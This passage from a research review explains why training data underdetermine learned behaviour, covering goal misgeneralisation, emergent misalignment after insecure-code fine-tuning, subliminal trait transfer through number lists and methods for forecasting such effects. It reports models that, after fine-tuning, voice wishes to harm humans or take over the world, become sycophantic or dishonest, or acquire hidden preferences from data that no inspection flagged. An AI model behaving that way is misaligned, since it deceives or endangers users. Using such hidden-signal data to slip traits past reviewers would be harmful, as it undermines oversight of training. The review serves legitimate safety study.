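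This explanation conflicts with the derivations in which simple statistics come first because gradient descent starts from small weights. In those derivations, the bias comes from the path that training takes, so a different optimiser could lead to a different rule. The result on Muon shows that an optimiser can change the order in which networks learn, but they may still end with the same rule. One could settle this by training networks with gradient descent and with Muon on the pictures where all cues agree, then comparing the cues they end up using. Mingard and colleagues themselves expect biases from the optimiser to matter more in large language models.

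### When a slightly wrong rule is more probable

Colour and shape fit the training pictures equally well, but a simple rule can also win when it fits slightly worse. Singular learning theory, a framework that the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes when this happens in Bayesian inference. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to the alignment of AI systems. After n examples, the weights around a given solution have a cost of approximately

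nℓ + λ ln n

and the solution with the lowest cost is the most probable. Here ℓ is the average loss, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. A small λ means that the weights can change in many ways with little effect on the loss.

Suppose a simple rule has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but its λ is lower by 10. The complex rule becomes more probable once n/ln n exceeds 10/0.01 = 1,000, at about 9,100 examples. With fewer examples, the simple and slightly wrong rule is more probable, although with unlimited data only the complex one would remain probable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that, for the same reason, a network could learn a simplified version of what its designers intended.

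When two rules fit equally well, only the λ term separates them, and the odds in favour of the simpler rule grow as n to the power of the difference in λ. With a difference of 10, ten times as many examples multiply the odds by ten billion. In the formula of Mingard and colleagues, the odds stay the same however many examples there are, because neither rule makes errors and (1 − ε)^m stays at 1. Adding more red squares and blue circles would therefore strengthen the preference for colour under the λ formula but not under that of Mingard and colleagues.

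The main evidence that the theory applies to trained networks comes from small transformers that infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues recount, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) found that training first approached a general solution with a low λ, then moved to one with a higher λ that relied on memorised training tasks. This matches the theory if more training steps have the same effect as more examples. Here the simpler solution was also the more general one, so a preference for simplicity is not always harmful. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD is not Bayesian inference and may not find the most probable weights.

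### Bits saved and bits added

The compression account in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, by Marty and colleagues, also predicts a switch from a simple rule to a complex one. Since the learner minimises the total of the bits that state a rule and the bits that correct its errors, the switch comes at

N = (extra bits to state the better rule) / (bits it saves per example)

Suppose a shortcut is wrong in 1% of cases, and a better rule is never wrong but takes 500 more bits to state. A predictor that gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.99 uses −log₂ 0.99 = 0.0145 bits to encode the correct answer when the shortcut is right and −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits when it is wrong. This averages 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.081 bits per example. The better rule saves this much per example on average, so its savings exceed the extra 500 bits after 500/0.081, or about 6,200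 examples.

| Errors of the shortcut | Bits saved per example | Examples before the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.286 | About 1,700 |
| 1% | 0.081 | About 6,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | About 44,000 |
| None | 0 | No switch |

The last row corresponds to the colour and shape example. As long as the shortcut makes no errors on the training data, no amount of that data will favour the better rule over it.

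The hard part is measuring how many bits a network needs to encode a rule. Marty and colleagues measured this by how slowly a network learns the rule. They trained networks on more and more examples, recorded the loss on new ones, and added up the amount by which it exceeded its final level. For example, if the loss is half a bit above its final level for the first 1,000 examples and then drops to that level, the rule takes 500 bits. To measure one feature at a time, they shuffled the others to remove their information.

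One test of the account used images of handwritten digits, which networks had to sort into digits below five and the rest. In one version, the digit always determined the label, while its colour, red or green, matched the label in 75% of images. Small networks with two hidden layers relied on colour when trained on few examples and on the digit when trained on more.

In another version, the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Red meant "five or more" in half of the images and "below five" in the other half, so colour alone did not predict the label. But a pattern in the last column of pixels showed which half an image belonged to, and the pattern and colour together determined the label exactly. To use this rule, a network had to memorise 100 patterns. As the training set grew, the networks switched from relying on the digit to relying on the patterns, so more data made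 them worse on new images in which only the digit was informative.

Across many variations of the task, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched from colour to the patterns had a correlation of 0.976 and were close in absolute terms. As predicted, networks switched sooner when colour was less reliable and later when there were more patterns to memorise. However, they switched gradually and used both features for a while, whereas the account predicts a sudden change.

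These are strong results for a forecast of which rule a network will use, though on a toy task. They also suggest why the switch might come earlier in large pretrained models, although Marty and colleagues did not test this. They argue that pretraining can supply part of a complex rule. If a model already has 450 of the 500 extra bits that the complex rule requires, it should switch from a shortcut with 1% errors to that rule after about 620 examples instead of 6,200.

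### The agent that ran past the coin

Networks that learn to act rather than to classify can also learn different rules from the same data. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The agents were rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

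In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one. In the game, the reward was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward in every training level. "Goal" here describes only what the agent does in the game, and is weaker than a value that steers choices across many kinds of situation.

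An agent that runs to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects can overstate how well it learned to seek them. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while an agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just mean that the first agent was better at surviving.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more often when just 2% of training levels put it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere in the level. But the amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents kept relying on its location until the cheese appeared across quite a large region.

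*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves conditions under which an agent can finish training with the wrong goal. Suppose the rewards are scaled so that the best possible score in a level is at most 1, and training stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best. If the two goals conflict in no more than 1% of training levels, an agent that always pursues the wrong one loses at most 0.01 on average, so it can still meet the stopping condition. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is, because that depends on the inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out.

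One remedy is to keep training the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese, these are the levels where the cheese is far from the corner. This provably prevents goal misgeneralisation if training comes close enough to the ideal. In experiments, existing methods of this kind did better than training on a fixed mix of levels, but still failed in some cases. They also need a way to generate levels that separate the goals, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

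### When the random seed decides

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently following colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated this by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

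Most of their agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the choice was between a yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line and others chose the gem, although the agents differed only in their random seed. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green light, and the agents receive the red, green and blue values as separate inputs, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green values. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of the difference to which of these an agent happened to use. If they are right, neither "follow the colour" nor "follow the shape" correctly describes the rule.

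In the experiments of Scimeca and colleagues, by contrast, networks with different seeds learned the same cue. Both results make sense if the seed matters mainly when two rules are about equally simple. Colour needed far fewer weights than shape, so the networks learned it every time. In the maze experiments, the red and green values are about equally easy to use, so the seed could affect which one the network learned. But the seed determined both the starting weights and the training levels, so the results don't show which made the difference.

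Only one of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### What a forecast needs besides the data

Predicting how a network will behave on inputs unlike its training data requires both the statistics of the data, to determine which rules fit, and a model of the inductive bias, to estimate how likely the network is to learn each of those rules. Researchers often build that model from networks they have already trained. Marty and colleagues trained networks on each feature separately to measure how hard it is to learn, and Scimeca and colleagues did much the same for each cue. Estimating λ also requires measuring a trained solution.

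*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes a Bayesian model that predicts which of two strategies a transformer will use, given how varied the training tasks are and how long training lasts. On linear regression tasks, the model accounts for 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on average. But it has three free parameters, which the researchers set by fitting the model to transformers they had already trained. The Bayesian model can therefore predict behaviour at settings between the ones they measured, but someone with only the training data could not have used it.

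Mingard and colleagues come closest to predicting what a network will learn without training it, because they sampled random weights to estimate P(f), the probability that a network computes the function f. This was feasible for networks with seven binary inputs, but it would not work for a language model, since almost no random setting of the weights produces a sentence.

Using earlier models to predict what a new one will learn is reasonable if they have similar inductive biases, and forecasts of loss from smaller training runs rely on a comparable assumption. But the activation function, the size of the starting weights and pretraining can all change the bias. The prediction also requires knowing which rules to consider. When Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all agreed with the label, the networks relied on ethnicity more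 than on the other two. None of the three fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used some cue that nobody had labelled.

Even with a complete list of rules and a good model of the bias, we could forecast only the probability of each outcome. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could check how often each behaviour occurs by training hundreds of agents, because each took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor. Developers of large language models can't afford to repeat the training even a few times, so they have no direct way to tell whether a finished model is typical or a one-in-512 exception.

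## How narrow fine-tuning data changes a model's wider behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model takes far less compute than training it from scratch, so researchers can do it many times and compare the results. It also makes underdetermination easy to see, since several thousand programming questions and answers don't determine how a chat model will reply to someone who says they are bored. Three experiments from 2025 found that fine-tuning on narrow data can change a model's replies to unrelated prompts like this one, contrary to the natural guess that they would stay the same.

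### Code, birds and numbers

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on simple coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned models expressed wishes to harm humans or take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. Broad bad behaviour after fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw is called emergent misalignment.

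The effect is real but uneven. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with four open models and about 6,000 coding examples. They gave the models 2,000 prompts from ordinary users and had another model score the replies from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil). The average score was 28, which suggests that many replies were still harmless.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a model's wider behaviour. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on outdated bird names behaved as if it were still the nineteenth century. For example, one of its answers gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct only from 1876 to 1889. The researchers called such effects "weird generalisation".

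In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data have no visible connection with the resulting behaviour. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), describes the design. A teacher model is told that it loves owls and then generates lists of random-looking numbers. A student model trained on these lists, without the instruction, becomes significantly more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although no list mentions animals.

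A reader would not notice such a signal if it were only a small difference in frequencies. Suppose a number appears in 1% of ordinary lists and 1.1% of the owl teacher's lists. In 100 lists of either kind, a reader would expect to see it about once. In 100,000 lists of each kind, the expected counts are 1,000 and 1,100, a difference of about three times the typical random variation. A computer could detect this difference, but a reader still couldn't tell from the count what the number has to do with owls.

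That connection lies in the model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding that raising a model's probability of "owl" also raised its probability of "087", and that putting "087" in the prompt could make the model favour owls. A different model may have no such link. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested this by training Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, and the other way round:

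| Teacher's favourite animal | Qwen before training | Qwen after OLMo's numbers | OLMo before training | OLMo after Qwen's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

The students named the teacher's animal less often in four of the six cases, and only slightly more often in the other two. Training on the same numbers can therefore give one model a preference and not another, so no statistic of the numbers alone could predict whether a given model will pick it up.

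Side effects of this kind also occur in commercial models. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that a dataset for teaching business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which the company discovered only after releasing the model.

### A character that fits the data

Marks and colleagues explain the first two results by what they call persona selection. To predict text written by many kinds of people, a language model has to learn to simulate many characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which answers users. Marks and colleagues predict that training the Assistant to give a particular answer to a request makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

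One explanation treats the training examples as evidence about the Assistant. Suppose the model's initial odds that the author is malicious rather than well-meaning are 1:100, and a malicious author is ten times as likely to leave a certain kind of flaw in code. One flawed answer raises the odds to 1:10, and three raise them to 10:1. On this account, the effect spreads because a malicious author would also do harm outside programming. Similarly, someone who uses old bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century and would give the number of US states at that time.

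On this account, the request should matter as much as the answer. If the user asks for insecure code, a well-meaning author would write it too, so the code doesn't change the odds that its author is malicious. In experiments with inoculation prompting, researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it explicitly, and, as predicted, the models no longer became broadly misaligned.

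Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which identified an internal feature that strongly influenced emergent misalignment. Strengthening the feature made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so fine-tuning had apparently used something the model had already learned.

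Persona selection gives less precise forecasts. Insecure code might come from a malicious programmer, but bad answers might also come from someone sarcastic. The theory can't predict which character the model will adopt unless we know how probable each one was under the model before fine-tuning. A fitting character is therefore easier to find after the experiment than before it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

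*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data can also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. To test this, the researchers had models from four families answer a questionnaire about morality while playing many roles, before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. If they are right, some of the bad behaviour comes from a poorly simulated character rather than a consistently malicious one.

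### Many small correlations

Number sequences are harder to explain by a character, since it's unclear what sort of person would write "087". Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the paper behind the lecture, propose a more general mechanism that they call log-linearity. They start from a system prompt s (standing instructions such as "You really love owls"), a user's prompt p and a response r, and assume that

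log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ turns the instructions into a list of about 10,000 numbers, and ψ does the same for the prompt and response together. This is an approximation, but earlier measurements on language models support it.

The owl instruction then pushes the model in the direction v = φ(s) − φ(no instructions). The product v · ψ(p, r) is positive if the instruction makes a response more likely. The teacher generated its numbers under the instruction, so this product is positive on average, though it may be tiny for any one list. Fine-tuning moves the student roughly along the sum of all the vectors ψ, and therefore towards v.

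Small contributions in the same direction add up, while random ones mostly cancel. Suppose each example is a vector of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions. If the vector is random, its component along any given direction is typically about 0.01, positive or negative. If 10,000 examples each have a component of +0.01 along v but are otherwise random, no single example stands out, because 0.01 is an ordinary size. But their components along v add up to 100, while those along any direction perpendicular to v typically add up to about 1, positive or negative.

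Real datasets are less tidy, because all the number lists also make the student more likely to write numbers. Syla and Li also assume that ψ hardly changes during fine-tuning and is roughly the same across models. If so, side effects should occur with ordinary data as well as artificial number lists, and should sometimes pass from one kind of model to another.

Aden-Ali and colleagues confirmed both predictions with preference data, pairs of responses with the better one marked. They found subsets of a general-purpose dataset that made models favour an animal, reply in a foreign language or adopt the manner of an evil ruler. Syla and Li report that Aden-Ali's team removed examples directly related to the behaviour and used only English examples in the language tests. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeated the test with five student models, four of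 them unrelated to the model used to choose the data. The selected data strengthened the intended behaviour more than random subsets did.

Number lists fail to work across models, which is a problem for the assumption that models share ψ. Perhaps models share ψ for ordinary sentences but not for strings of digits. The theory gives no reason to expect this, and Syla and Li cite evidence that some of the linear structure is consistent across models even for nonsensical text.

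An experimenter can often give a model a trait by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that, in both Qwen and OLMo models, traits that a steering vector can't produce also fail to pass from teacher to student through number lists. Someone could therefore forecast which traits will transfer by testing the vector before training a student. This requires access to the teacher as well as the data.

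The trait a student picks up can be complex, and it can differ from the teacher's. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's preference for one colour can appear in the student as a preference for another. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that number lists can pass on traits too complex for a simple system prompt to produce. In one test, students learned something about the outputs of a small random network. No character in ordinary text would know those outputs, so persona selection can't explain this result. The result also falls outside the basic form of log-linearity, which describes each behaviour by a system prompt.

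### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which a model behaves worst on prompts that resemble its fine-tuning data and less badly on others. They tested this on 12 combinations of six models (14 to 32 billion weights) and four datasets (insecure code and bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports).

Before fine-tuning the model, they used it to measure how closely each test prompt resembled the training prompts. They recorded one layer's activity at the last token of each training prompt and averaged these vectors to get a centre. A test prompt's distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its vector and the centre. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its replies to 822 test prompts, all of which allowed a harmful answer.

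Next, they sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20, and compared each group's average distance with its average evil score. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and is −1 if one order is the exact reverse of the other, averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations. It was −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning, so the prompts alone don't explain the pattern.

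Another experiment compared training on conversational examples with training on the same material written as code, and tested the models on conversational questions. Changing only the format of the training data from conversation to code reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

Li and colleagues also question whether misalignment has a single internal direction. They extracted a direction from each fine-tuned model by comparing its activity on different responses. In OLMo, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers to 4.5% of the test questions. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

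These experiments are good evidence that the training data affect where misbehaviour appears. But the correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the reply to a single prompt, because averaging 20 prompts removes most of the variation that distance doesn't explain. If the relationship is linear and the remaining variation is independent, a correlation of about −0.23 across individual prompts would become −0.73 across groups of 20. Distance would account for about 5% of the variance between individual prompts.

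There are several other limits:

- Li and colleagues show the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, and they could identify it only after fine-tuning. Many other layers gave similar results, however.
- For the three advice datasets, prompts near the centre were also more open-ended. A request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence. Insecure code showed no such pattern, so this can't be the whole explanation.
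- The scores came from another language model, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with those of human readers.
- Adding random tokens to a question changed the evil score by 50 points or more on average, and distance hardly predicted these changes. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores did better, but that method is no use before fine-tuning.

More fundamentally, the experimenters already knew that the datasets were harmful. A harmless dataset, such as a collection of good recipes, also has a centre. Distance from the centre can suggest where an effect will be strongest, but not whether the effect will be misalignment, old-fashioned opinions or nothing of interest.

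Li and colleagues present one result as evidence against persona selection. They made models misbehave without fine-tuning, either by instructing them to act evil or by putting eight examples of evil replies in the prompt. They then computed the same correlation with distance from the insecure-code data:

| Cause of the misbehaviour | Qwen3.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder | OLMo 3.1 | Gemma 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
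| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to act evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil replies in the prompt | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 | +0.43 |

On average, only fine-tuning produced misbehaviour that faded with distance from the training data, so fine-tuning isn't equivalent to telling the model to be evil. Results varied widely, though, and in OLMo the instruction produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning. Persona selection also doesn't require the new character to appear equally strongly everywhere. If the model treats the malicious author as one of several possibilities, a prompt that resembles the training data could make that author more probable.

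### Training, earlier knowledge and data

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied the training process, the model's earlier knowledge and the data separately. They first fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules. The better the model fitted this narrow data, the more misaligned it became on other subjects. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the largest exception to this trend was about two points out of 100. No schedule produced a model that fitted the financial advice equally well and behaved clearly better on other subjects.

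They then tried to predict the score of each test question from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. This explained 20% to 50% of the variance in scores on questions left out of the fit. The fit used scores from the fine-tuned model, so this isn't a forecast from data alone, but it shows that the model's representation of a question before fine-tuning affects how it answers that question afterwards. The remaining variance must depend partly on the fine-tuning data, since different datasets gave different scores for the same question.

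Finally, they compared how fine-tuning changed the activity for training prompts and for test prompts. The changes were similar, especially where the activity for the two kinds of prompt had overlapped more before fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for randomly chosen directions. In the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. This supports Li and colleagues' view that a model extends what it learned to prompts it represents similarly.

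Persona selection does not easily explain one of their controls. Fine-tuning on human-written answers about chemistry produced broad misalignment whether the answers were the most upvoted or the most downvoted, although the downvoted ones had a larger effect. Highly upvoted chemistry answers are little evidence of a malicious character. A likelier explanation, which Zhang and colleagues also raise as a possibility, is that further training of any kind can erase some of a model's earlier safety training. Emergent misalignment may therefore involve both a new tendency to do harm and the loss of an earlier tendency to avoid it.

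Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a behaviour spreads from one subject to another. They fine-tuned five models in many ways and compared the share of bad answers on the training subject, p_in, with the share on another subject, p_out. The points lay close to a straight line after a transformation:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For example, if α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 16% of questions on the other subject. If it gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, that 16% would rise to 31%.

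Each pair of training and question subjects had its own line, which the models mostly shared. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the line rather than off it. When a model was left out of the fit, the line explained a median of 67% of the variance in its unsafe answers and 94% in its sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). OLMo was one exception. After training on extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

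The choice of layers to train made a larger difference. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for questions about home repairs was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three. The training data were the same, so data statistics alone can't determine how far the behaviour spreads.

For sycophancy, the choice of layers hardly mattered, and the rates inside and outside the training subject were nearly equal. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast. Models trained to be sycophantic in one field showed the trait strongly in others, while evil carried over more weakly. Sycophancy seems to spread much as a character trait would, whereas unsafe advice depends more on the subject.

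### Which explanation fits which case

Persona selection is the best explanation for the bird names. Birds and the number of American states have little in common, but a nineteenth-century writer would use old names for the birds and give an old count of the states. Berczi, Kim and colleagues report in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* that a few harmless biographical facts in a prompt can make a model answer as the person they describe. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the model must already be able to simulate that person. Log-linearity could also explain the bird names, since old names and old facts occur in the same books, but it doesn't predict that the period will matter more than anything else the examples share. Distance seems the least suitable explanation, though confirming this would require measuring how close a question about states is to the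 bird data.

For the number lists, log-linearity and the steering-vector account have the strongest support. They explain how a signal too weak to see in any single example can affect the student, and the steering-vector account also predicts which preferences will pass to the student. Distance from the training data gives the wrong prediction, because a question about favourite animals looks nothing like a list of numbers. We don't yet know why selected preference data work across model families and number lists don't.

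The results of fine-tuning on insecure code need more than one explanation. Persona selection explains what kind of behaviour appears and why it matters whether the requests openly ask for insecure code. Distance from the training data better explains the effect of format and the differences between test questions. The two explanations overlap, because changing the requests in the training data also moves their centre. One way to compare them is to measure that movement and check whether it is large enough to explain why the misalignment disappears when the requests openly ask for insecure code. If a small movement removes nearly all the misalignment, the meaning of the request must matter in a way that distance doesn't capture.

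So far, researchers have mostly applied these explanations to results they already knew. Ye and colleagues point out that each explanation implies a way to predict side effects, but that a few dozen known examples are too few to test them. They have since generated 6,575 datasets with side effects. Machine-learning researchers could predict these side effects only slightly better than chance.

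## Tests of forecasting behaviour before training

Explanations of side effects are easier to compare when they are used to predict results that nobody has seen yet. Several research groups set up such tests in 2026. In most of them, a forecaster is given a dataset, a model and a behaviour, and estimates how likely fine-tuning the model on the dataset is to make the behaviour more common. The forecasts are about behavioural tendencies rather than values.

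### How to score a forecast

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote over 5,000 forecasting questions about 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy. They measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one bad answer out of four. In one sycophancy question, a user asks whether putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move, and the bad answer is an enthusiastic yes. Each model answered every multiple-choice question 20 times before and 20 times after fine-tuning.

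Fine-tuning on almost anything shifts a model's answers a little. Chen and colleagues therefore counted a failure mode as having emerged only if the rise in bad answers passed two tests. It had to be statistically significant across the 200 questions, and it had to exceed a threshold based on how much the same model's answers shift after fine-tuning on harmless material, such as questions about astronomy or law. A failure mode emerged in 95 (22%) of the 426 cases they kept for testing.

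Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 60% and 30% to two cases where the behaviour emerges, and 40%, 20% and 10% to three where it doesn't. Three scores are common:

- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random case where the behaviour emerges gets a higher forecast than a random case where it doesn't. Here there are six such pairs, and five are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.
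- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Here it is 0.172, and lower is better.
- Balanced accuracy requires a yes-or-no answer. If every forecast above 35% counts as a yes, the forecaster is right in half of the cases where the behaviour emerges and two thirds of the others. The average of the two is 58%.

If the forecaster halved all its probabilities, the AUROC would stay at 0.83, because their ranking would not change, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.253. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading in Chen and colleagues' test, because always answering "no" would be right 78% of the time, even though its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. Always answering "22%" would give a Brier score of 0.173, and a useful forecaster should score lower.

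### Forecasts from a model's internal activity

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues described persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. To find one, they average the activity over responses that show the trait, do the same for responses that don't, and subtract. They then use the vector v to calculate a dataset's projection difference:

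ΔP = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v

Here x is a prompt from the dataset, y is the dataset's response to it, and y′ is the response the model would give before fine-tuning. The function a gives the average activity in one layer over a response, and v has length 1. A large positive ΔP suggests that training on the data will strengthen the trait.

The subtraction matters because some prompts call for the trait. Suppose a dataset contains a villain's speech that scores 3.0 along the evil direction. If the model's own version would score 2.8, training on the dataset's version should change the model little. A piece of bad medical advice might score only 1.5, but it is more worrying than the speech if the model's own advice would score 0.1.

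The method assumes that fine-tuning moves a model along directions it already has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this assumption by showing that adding such directions to the activity of a model that hasn't been fine-tuned makes it broadly misaligned. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), persona vectors from early in pretraining can still steer the finished model.

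Such a score can also rank individual training examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) compares its own scores with the projection difference, and tests such rankings by training on different parts of the data and measuring the trait again. Some examples in a flawed dataset strengthened the trait more than others. But researchers have to name a trait before they can compute its vector, so they can't use the projection difference to find a trait that nobody has thought of.

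Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used a method that doesn't need a vector for each trait. They run the training examples through the model before fine-tuning, record the activity at the last token of each example, and average it. They then ask the model test questions while changing its activity in every layer:

new activity = activity on the question + α × average activity on the training data

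The scaling factor α controls the strength of the change. The forecast is the share of answers that show the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues tried this on four datasets designed to make a model favour pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City. People and language models had removed any example with a visible connection to the favourite. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in what was left. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

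| Favourite | Rate before fine-tuning | Forecast | Rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. For Reagan, the method predicted the right direction but did not predict that the model would name him almost every time. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the rate fell sharply. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also lowered the New York rate, to 0.8%, so most of the drop probably had little to do with the hidden preference. The method apparently failed to capture this general effect of fine-tuning.

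Even the good forecasts are less impressive than they look, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. In a separate test on 32 of the Reagan examples, the forecast was 18.8% with α = 1, 21.4% with α = 2 and 3.2% with α = 3. The model tends to produce repetitive nonsense when α is 3 or more, so a user could rule out some values. But to make a real forecast, they would have to choose α before knowing the outcome.

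They also forecast how often the same model would give unsafe replies, which was 40.75% of the time before fine-tuning:

| Training data | Forecast | Rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

All four forecasts have the right direction. However, a developer who used them to choose the safest dataset would have picked the insecure code, although the instructions that included safety topics raised the rate least.

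For the panda data, the method took 449 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. But it requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies don't provide for most commercial models. Wang and colleagues also didn't test it on a mixture of ordinary and biased examples, where the average would presumably contain less of the signal.

### Comparing preferred and rejected responses

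Preference data are easier to inspect in one respect, because each example already pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that distinguish the two in Dolci, an open preference dataset. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

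To find the concepts, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a refusal or a hyperlink. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active together and sorted the preference pairs by topic. For each topic and group of features, they calculated

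Δ = average disparity within the topic − average disparity in the other pairs

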